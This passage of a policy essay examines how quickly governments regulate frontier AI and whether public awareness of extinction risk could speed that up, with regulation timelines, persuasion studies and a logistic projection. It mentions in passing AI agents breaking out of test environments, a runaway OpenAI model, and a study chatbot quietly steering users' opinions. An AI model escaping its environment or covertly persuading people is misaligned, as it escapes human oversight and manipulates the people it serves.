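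The rules most relevant to existential risk came sooner. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use, which suited chatbots poorly because they have so many uses. After ChatGPT's release, negotiators added duties for general-purpose models, including a requirement that developers of the most powerful ones assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties began in August 2025, two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. A voluntary code of practice on how to comply lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

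Europe moved much faster on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos, and it often did. Some of the images showed children. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the resulting ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal broke.

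The ban, Europe's fastest AI rule, was easier to pass than most because the victims were identifiable and few companies wanted to defend the practice in public. It also didn't need its own bill. Legislators added it to the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. The same amendment postponed Europe's slowest AI rules.

Enforcement has barely begun. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban began. The ten sites had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. A day is too short to judge enforcement, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop such tools spreading. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover,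 whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). That is large enough to matter to big companies, but small, anonymous website operators may be harder to fine.

### Washington: voluntary tests and emergency orders

No US federal law requires companies to test frontier models for catastrophic risks before release. The closest thing is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before wider release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that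 the White House abruptly postponed that draft after inviting AI executives to the signing.

The order changed policy only to a limited extent, though it was a sharp change of direction for an administration that had spent 2025 removing rules, and Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) treated it as one. Its first paragraph criticises "overly burdensome regulation", and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any power to require companies to get a licence or approval for a model. The administration finished the testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still unpublished.

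The government has also used powers it already had. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order in mid-June that forced it to take two of its best models offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. If this account is right, Washington can restrict a model within days of its release, though officials can drop restrictions improvised this way just as quickly. Five Democratic senators complained that the White House was governing by shifting, improvised orders, and asked what standards it used to judge models.

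The main testing body may not be independent either. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) began as the US AI Safety Institute. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, lists plans to require independent tests of advanced models and to make companies liable when AI systems cause harm. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that Democrats think AI's rapid growth demands action. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory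 rules and said after the election that he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI.

A veto would be hard to override, because that takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the Democrats at 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few seats undecided. On those figures, the Democrats would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate if every member votes. They could instead add AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Congress must pass every year, as EU legislators added the nudification ban to the Omnibus. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto is useful because it should push Congress towards lighter rules.

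Two senior Republican senators, John Thune and Ted Cruz, were already negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. The negotiators had not published the text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

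A federal law could also weaken existing protection. The Senate draft would override state laws, as would a bipartisan House proposal described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said the House proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If a weak federal law replaced stronger state laws, it would count as a government response but leave people less safe.

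The states have moved faster than Congress. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's law makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state stop a model. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker.

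California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024. Two years later, on 18 November 2026, he proposed much stronger powers. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes them as emergency authority to shut down AI systems, mandatory outside oversight, minimum safety standards and a cap on recursive self-improvement. Newsom leaves office in January, so the plan's fate depends on the next governor and the legislature. The federal government may resist it. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against an AI law in Colorado.

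The table shows the lags so far. American rows start in August 2023, when Pew first found a majority more concerned than excited about AI. European rows start from whatever prompted each rule.

| Rule | Start | Binding from | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order to report safety tests | August 2023 | January 2024, revoked January 2025 | 5 months |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Grok scandal, December 2025 | December 2026 | 11 months |
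| California's frontier AI law | August 2023 | January 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| New York's frontier AI law | August 2023 | January 2027 | 3 years 5 months |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 or August 2028 | 6 years 7 months or 7 years 3 months |
| US federal law on frontier AI | August 2023 | None by December 2026 | More than 3 years 4 months |

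The lag for frontier AI, two and a half to three and a half years, is shorter than for most of the earlier dangers. But the state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and no American statute yet contains rules that could stop a dangerous model.

### What officials know, and what they think voters want

In a spring 2026 Punchbowl News survey of senior congressional staffers, 93% expected the cost of living to be among voters' top three issues. Only 7% of Democratic staffers and 5% of Republican staffers expected AI or data centres to be. The question was about voters, so the answers reflect how much electoral pressure staffers expected, not how worried they were about AI themselves.

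The staffers were right about that, since AI was not among voters' top priorities shortly before the election. But a 2019 study by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that senior congressional staffers often misjudged what their constituents thought about policies such as gun background checks and limits on carbon emissions.

Even so, AI was more visible in the campaign than the staffers' answers suggest. WilmerHale describes it as a newly prominent issue, with candidates from both parties raising job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. In the spring, GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* quoted an analyst who expected AI to be "background music" that made people more anxious about the economy. Neither account suggests that many candidates campaigned on the risk of losing control of AI.

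Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed officials from American cities, counties and townships in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Most supported federal regulation of AI, and support among Republican officials grew from a minority to a majority between the two surveys. Many officials felt they didn't know enough to make decisions about AI. There are few similar surveys of national legislators outside the United States, so it's hard to tell whether the EU acted earlier because its politicians were more worried or because its institutions regulate more readily.

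### Is public awareness what's missing?

Governments sometimes act before the public is worried. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before anyone else. The Record reported that on 2 December, three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards. Because the agency acted before the public knew the reason, the delay between public worry and government action was effectively zero for this danger.

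But the officials had a remedy ready. The US government had published the newer standards in 2024, after about eight years of work, which began because researchers feared quantum computers would break the old ones. Nobody has an equivalent standard for keeping control of highly capable AI. Private briefings also work best when officials can act on their own authority. If they need Congress to pass a law or an industry to accept large losses, they need political support, which is harder to build in secret.

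The other half of the argument is that majorities are already worried and governments mostly haven't acted on their concerns. A Reuters poll from October 2026, cited by Claims Journal, found that most American voters wanted new AI rules and thought neither Congress nor the administration took the risks seriously enough. If a lack of public worry isn't what keeps governments from acting, more worry might achieve little.

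Rivalry with China is the administration's main reason for refusing a slowdown. It's a serious objection to a unilateral pause, but a much weaker one to safety tests, which the administration already asks companies to take part in. A 30-day review delays a company much less than a year's pause would, and the delay is about the same whether the review is voluntary or mandatory.

Lobbying is another obstacle. GZERO Media reported that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised $125 million to oppose candidates who favour regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law and faced more than $1 million in negative advertising. The money may have backfired by letting Bores campaign against a small group of AI oligarchs. Voters still elected a Congress that is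 keener on regulation, though they had many other reasons to choose Democrats.

Companies and politicians also disagree about what to do. 高 reports that OpenAI wants one national standard to replace state laws, while Anthropic wants mandatory tests and government power to block dangerous models, and wants state laws to stay in force until Congress passes something at least as strong. Google has proposed an industry-funded body under federal supervision. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models that anyone can download. A senator convinced that AI is dangerous would still have to choose between these plans, and making more voters aware of the danger wouldn't settle which is best.

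### The reply: worry has to become a priority

People who consider awareness the bottleneck can accept all of this and reply that salience is missing. Politicians lose little by ignoring a worry that few people vote on. If the worry starts to decide elections, lobbying becomes somewhat less effective and legislators have a reason to settle their differences. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared fights over corporate takeover rules in several countries. Business groups usually got what they wanted when few voters were paying attention, but lost much of that advantage when the issue became prominent. Burstein's review and the study of American states also found a stronger link between opinion and law on salient issues.

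Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could create enough support for AI regulation to overcome Trump's opposition. Congress is already preparing proposals, so one of Kingdon's three conditions is partly in place, as it was before WorldCom's admission.

Governments don't always act, even when an issue has the public's attention. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun sales. In April 2013, a Senate proposal to extend the checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. The minority who opposed it were organised and more likely to vote on the issue. Congress didn't pass a narrower gun law until June 2022, after another school shooting. AI regulation doesn't yet face that kind of opposition among ordinary voters, but the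 growing split between liberals and conservatives could create it.

It also matters which AI risk people worry about. Cruz cancelled a committee session on frontier AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, has promised to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres. Voters could make AI a priority in 2028 and get laws about electricity bills and children's chatbots, but none about loss of control. Some of those laws might still help. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with power over AI companies. Such an agency could start by policing chatbots and later regulate more dangerous systems.

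## Can campaigns make awareness spread faster?

If politicians will act on worry about AI only once it becomes a public priority, campaigners could try to make it one instead of waiting for events to do so. Researchers have mostly tested this by showing people a video, an article or a speech and asking their views right afterwards. Many people change their answers, but there is much less evidence that the change lasts, that a campaign could reach enough people, or that those people would then act.

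### A few minutes of news

Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory, each with 50 American or Dutch participants recruited through Prolific. Participants answered the Observatory's open question about the most likely causes of extinction and estimated the chance that AI would cause it in the next century. They then watched a video or read an article about the danger and answered again. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it up.

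On average, 40% of participants did so, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

The participants had only just seen the warning, and some of them probably gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. There was also no comparison group that watched something else. Hardly any of the Americans had listed AI beforehand, so nearly all of them could have added it, but most participants neither added AI nor moved it up their list.

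In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Awareness rose in 52% of those who saw an item from The Economist and about 30% of those who saw one from Fox News. Trust may explain the gap, since more than 80% of participants trusted The Economist at least somewhat and under 60% trusted Fox. But with 50 people per item, a 22-point gap is barely outside the margin of error. A commenter on the first study pointed out that 74% of Prolific's users had voted for Joe Biden. A campaign aimed at Republicans might get better results from Fox.

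The most encouraging figure comes from the study with the weakest design, a pilot by the campaigner Noah Wilson. In it, 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts on AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned. Wilson didn't measure their concern beforehand, and asking people whether they have just learned something encourages them to say yes.

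### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a longer and more demanding kind of persuasion. In March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Attendees were given the same anonymous survey before and after the event, and the organisers could match the answers of 89 people.

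The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, and 61% chose the same range both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because the study records each range by its midpoint and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

The audience was also unusual. Its median answer was already 50% before the talk, so most of the people there had come to hear an argument they already took seriously. (The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%, although the Harvard question told people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded.) Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have been less impressed. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, though Kestin and Soares acknowledge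 most of these limits.

Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. A campaign probably has most of its effect on people hearing the case for the first time, and there are fewer of those people every year.

### What is left after two months

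None of these studies checked whether people still held their new views a week later. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) did follow up with their participants, though their messages were about jobs rather than extinction. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by an invented politician who warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or nothing.

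The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people and found no difference between the groups. A survey of that size has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could have missed half the original effect, but probably not much of the effect survived.

Other research on persuasion suggests that a campaign's format affects how long its effects last. In 2006, the Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let political scientists randomise when and where its television ads ran. The ads changed voters' preferences a lot, but most of the effect had gone within about a week. In 2015, canvassers in Miami held ten-minute doorstep conversations with voters about prejudice against transgender people, and asked them to recall being judged unfairly themselves. David Broockman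 and Joshua Kalla found that the conversations reduced prejudice and that the effect was still present three months later.

Chatbots might offer such conversations cheaply, but they may be better at weakening people's views than at strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but never more confident. If the same holds for AI risk, chatbots would be more useful for raising doubts in people who are sure there is no danger than for making mildly worried people care enough to vote on the issue.

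Even a lasting change of mind may not lead to action. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of people said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% did. Part of the drop occurred because the link to the petition appeared only at the end of a long survey. But the pessimistic statement didn't make people any more likely to say they would sign, even though it increased their support for government action.

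### Persuading 43 million people

The Existential Risk Observatory measured unprompted awareness in the United States at 34% in August 2026. To raise it to 50%, campaigns would have to get about 43 million more of the country's roughly 270 million adults to name AI as a possible cause of extinction. The survey's Prolific sample probably overstates awareness, so the real number would be larger.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Adding a third step, remembering it, gives

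people gained = R × u × a × k.

Here R is the number of people who receive the message, u is the share of them who don't already name AI, a is the share of those who accept the message, and k is the share who still hold the view later. In the polls, u is 0.66, and a is generously set at 40%, the figure from Georgiadis's study. If everyone kept the view (k = 1), a campaign would need 164 million adults to watch a video or read an article. The Observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last, and with k = 0.5 the campaign would need 327 million adults, which is more than the country has.

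The table applies the same values to audiences of different sizes. The book is a hypothetical example, and few books of this kind sell a million copies. *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 climate documentary, earned about $24 million in American cinemas, which corresponds to somewhat under four million tickets. *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, drew about 100 million American viewers in one evening in 1983.

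| Item | American audience | Rise in awareness at first | Rise left if half fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very successful book | 1 million | 0.1 points | 0.05 points |
| *An Inconvenient Truth* in cinemas | 3.7 million | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| *The Day After* | 100 million | 10 points | 5 points |

Even the biggest of these would supply less than a third of the 16 points. The real figures would probably be lower, because people who buy a book or a ticket tend to be interested already. Reaching a large audience also doesn't necessarily change opinions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* counts *The Day After* among the films that made an issue more prominent, but when William Adams and colleagues telephoned Americans just before and just after it was broadcast, they found almost no change in opinion.

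The calculation leaves out word of mouth, which could multiply the effect of a film or a book if the people it persuades then persuade others. It also treats everyone in the audience alike, but a book that persuades only a few hundred legislators and officials could matter far more than one would estimate from its sales. Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After* before it aired and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed, though historians disagree about how much the film influenced his later arms control policy.

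Reaching people is harder than persuading them once they are listening. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate how much AI can sway voters, because nobody can make people have that open conversation outside a study.

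AI is a strong persuader when people engage with it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that it was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Its advantage came mostly from supplying more information, faster. But Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that this power hasn't shown up outside experiments, and the difficulty of getting people to listen is a plausible reason.

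Wilson paid about $1.57 for each of the 80 strangers in the pilot study. At that price, getting 164 million adults to read one page would cost about $258 million, though most of those adults don't answer surveys for pay.

### Jobs, children or extinction

A campaign also has to choose what to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a study by researchers from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was the most compelling and which was the least. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

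Forced choices like these are good for ranking messages but can't show whether any of them works. Even the lowest-ranked message might persuade people who saw it alone. Respondents said what would make them likely to act, but the petition experiment shows how much stated intentions can differ from actions. The survey also ran in October 2025, before AI agents broke out of their test environments. In the study's own focus groups, people worried about jobs but seldom saw them as a political issue, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

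The messages people share can differ from the ones that persuade them. *A policy-focused TikTok improved opinions of Kamala Harris* (Petrova, 2026) covers an experiment on Harris's 2024 TikTok campaign. Trendy clips encouraged sharing, but policy ads did more to improve people's opinion of Harris.

People who care mainly about extinction therefore face a dilemma. A campaign about jobs and children might spread widely and win all the laws it wants on retraining and chatbots for teenagers, while companies carry on building systems that nobody can control. A campaign about extinction addresses the danger they care about but may not reach enough people.

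Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI catastrophes, present harms or benefits, or read none. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of those harms slightly lower, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with a larger sample.

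That is good evidence against the critics, but campaigners need to know the reverse, whether worrying about jobs leads people to worry about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one danger generally doesn't crowd out concern about another, but that is a weaker effect than one concern leading to another.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests how a message could do both. In July 2026, the research firm played a script about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions moment by moment. The script began with present problems, then cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei that AI could be catastrophic. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with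 an account of OpenAI's runaway model from that summer. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not be the only reason for the improvement. But AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* also suggests that quoting authorities works badly. It compared arguments for AI risk, and the appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst.

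Telling people that advanced AI will arrive soon doesn't seem to raise their concern. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 Americans that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Support for government action hardly changed. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more believable.

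Campaigners may be able to avoid this dilemma by winning support for policy without persuading everyone that AI could end humanity. In the first round of focus groups, people supported all six proposed measures, including government tests of AI systems and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, found that fear raised people's sense of the risk, but that showing them regulation could work seemed to matter even more for winning their support for it. The measures people support for other reasons would also have to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which mandatory safety tests might do but a retraining scheme would not.

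### Money on the other side

Campaigners also have opponents, such as Leading the Future, a fund that works against candidates who favour regulation. It follows a method that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024. The companies' main fund, Fairshake, and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on that year's elections, including about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the chair of the Senate's banking committee, who lost his seat. Most of the ads didn't mention cryptocurrency. This kind of spending can work without changing anyone's mind about the product, because it shows other legislators that they could lose their seats if they oppose the industry.

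The industry isn't united. Meta has set up its own election funds, while Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports regulation. Companies are also trying to influence what people hear about AI. *Anthropic, OpenAI Try to Ease Public Anxiety* reports that OpenAI bought TBPN, a podcast favorable to the technology industry, and put it under its top global affairs executive.

It seems hard to persuade people with praise for AI. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy. In the three-country experiment, the optimistic statement cut demand for government intervention by 2.6 points, well under half the increase from the pessimistic statement.

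But doubt can be enough to delay action, as it was with tobacco, so opponents don't need to make people enthusiastic. Both the optimistic and the balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition. In the AI Impacts survey, adding counterarguments reversed the effect of the arguments for AI risk, though the survey was casual and answering each counterargument might have restored the effect.

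### Could raising the alarm do harm?

Some people who take the risk seriously think campaigners should be careful about hurrying. Alarm can fade before anyone has a workable law ready, and a second attempt may then be harder because the story is no longer new. Campaigners who name a date also risk their credibility if the date passes and nothing has happened. The UC Merced result suggests that near dates persuade few people anyway, so naming one seems to offer little gain for that risk.

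A loud campaign could also widen the split between the parties, though the experiments are more reassuring about this than the polls. Battiston and colleagues found that messages mostly moved people away from their existing views, and that even one-sided messages didn't drive people to opposite extremes. But they used an invented politician and ran the study in 2024, before Trump began calling fears of extinction a hoax. A warning from a real Democrat in 2026 might have a very different effect.

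The most serious objection is that warnings attract people to the technology. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme that built the first one. Something similar has happened with AI. In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but fear of what Google would do with AI was also one of Musk's reasons for co-founding OpenAI.

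Campaigners can reply that this argument was much stronger before ChatGPT. Governments and investors now know that AI is powerful, and companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it, so staying quiet would mainly leave voters uninformed. Wilson argues that commercial pressure will push companies to go faster whatever their staff think, and that only a mass movement could force governments to counter that pressure.

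There is also a little evidence on how the public reacts. Georgiadis found that learning about the danger didn't increase support for military involvement in AI, and that people who had become more aware widely supported regulation. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits America set for itself, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. These findings are somewhat reassuring about voters, but officials who fear losing a race could still respond to the same warning by spending more on AI.

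## On current trends, which comes first?

If campaigns have little effect, awareness may keep growing at roughly its pace since ChatGPT came out. Projecting that pace forward gives a value for A, which we can add to the response lags and compare with the deadlines. The result is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it assumes that governments start to act once half of adults name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of human extinction, and that assumption may well be wrong.

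### Turning five surveys into a date

On an S-curve, percentages don't rise in a straight line, but their log-odds do. The log-odds of a share p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and rearranging the logistic formula gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = r(t − t0).

Log-odds are negative below 50% and zero at 50%. We can therefore estimate when the figure would reach 50% by fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the Existential Risk Observatory's five figures and finding when the line reaches zero.

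| Survey | Months since December 2022 | Share naming AI | Log-odds | Share on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 0 | 7% | −2.587 | 8.5% |
| April 2023 | 4 | 12% | −1.992 | 9.8% |
| April 2024 | 16 | 15% | −1.735 | 14.5% |
| December 2025 | 36 | 24% | −1.153 | 26.3% |
| August 2026 | 44 | 34% | −0.663 | 32.5% |

The average month is 20 and the average log-odds are −1.626. Multiplying each survey's distance from month 20 by its log-odds and summing the products gives 56.19. The squared distances add up to 1,504. The slope of the best-fitting line is the first sum divided by the second, or 0.0374 a month, so the odds grow by about 57% a year. The line passes through −1.626 at month 20 and reaches zero 1.626/0.0374 = 43.5 months later, at the end of March 2028. Giving more weight to the more precise surveys moves that date by less than a month.

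The last two surveys alone suggest faster growth. Between them, the log-odds rose by 0.489 in eight months, or 0.061 a month. At that pace, the remaining 0.663 would take another 11 months, and half of adults would name AI by about July 2027.

Each survey had only 300 participants, so both dates are uncertain. For the five-survey line, the 95% confidence interval from sampling error alone is 0.029 to 0.046 for the slope and August 2027 to March 2029 for the 50% date. For the two-survey line, the interval for the date is December 2026 to October 2030, which is too wide to be much use. Neither interval accounts for Prolific users being unrepresentative of the public or for the possibility that growth isn't logistic.

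Extrapolating from two surveys has also failed before. In April 2023, the same method would have predicted that 45% of Americans would name AI a year later, but the real figure was 15%. The longer fit has done better so far. A line through the first four surveys predicts 30% or 31% for August 2026, within the margin of error of the Observatory's 34%. That line reaches 50% in July 2028, so adding the newest survey makes the date only about four months earlier.

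### How far AI would get in the meantime

If time horizons double every four months, they will be about six and a half times as long in July 2027 as in August 2026, and 29 times as long by the end of March 2028. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a slightly longer doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which would make them about 6 and 23 times as long. So a nine-month delay in awareness corresponds to AI being able to do tasks roughly four or more times as long.

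*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important new capabilities with the time needed to assess and respond to them. When the interval is shorter, new capabilities arrive before the response to the last ones is ready. Even then, the gap between capability and control doesn't necessarily widen, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or a company may hold a model back until further safeguards exist. For example, a rule that requires tests before every release could apply to several generations of models without anyone rewriting it.

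### Adding deadlines and response lags

The table adds response lags of one, three and seven years to the two awareness dates. One year is roughly how long the EU took to ban nudification apps, three years is about how long the frontier AI laws took, and seven years is about how long Europe's duties for high-risk systems will have taken. Where a cell gives a range, the better result assumes the July 2027 date and the worse one assumes March 2028.

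| Response lag | Rules in force | Early deadline, end of 2027 | Middle deadline, end of 2030 | Late deadline, end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Mid-2028 to spring 2029 | Too late by 6 to 15 months | In time by 21 to 30 months | In time by about 12 years |
| 3 years | Mid-2030 to spring 2031 | Too late by about 3 years | Between 6 months early and 3 months late | In time by about 10 years |
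| 7 years | Mid-2034 to spring 2035 | Too late by about 7 years | Too late by about 4 years | In time by about 6 years |

The middle cell is the only one where the awareness date decides whether the rules arrive in time. The timing of the deadline matters most, because the early deadline is too soon for any of these response lags and the late one leaves plenty of time for all of them. With the middle deadline, the response lag usually matters more than the speed of awareness. If the three deadlines are equally likely, a one-year response has a two-thirds chance of arriving in time and a seven-year response has a one-third chance, regardless of the awareness date.

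American elections make those nine months matter even less, because the next federal election is in November 2028 whether half of adults name AI by July 2027 or by March 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that 46% of voters have negative feelings about AI and 26% have positive ones, so it could be an issue in that year's presidential race. The winners would take office in January 2029. A law that took effect within a year of that would come well before the middle deadline, but one that took three years would come in early 2032, which is too late.

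Within a few months, forecasters can also move the deadline by more than the gap between the two awareness dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift in November. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029, and the group now expects it in 2027.

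The date depends on the method, even within that one update. The group's own model, adjusted to match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, gives a median of February 2027, which would leave even a government that started work today less than three months. Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing promising experiments gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028, in which case the fastest combination in the table would just about arrive in time.

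Other evidence favours later deadlines. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, says the recent trend suggests a median of three years to AGI, or early 2029. But it predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on computing power and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports on a panel of experts who predicted each other's views. On average, they thought 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario most closely. Readers pointed out to the institute that this figure isn't the probability of rapid progress, but it does suggest that most of the panel expects something slower.

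A rule that arrives in time may still not fit the technology. California's threshold for training computation, for example, may already be out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such thresholds may also miss improvements that developers can now get by using more computing each time a model runs.

### What if a majority isn't the trigger?

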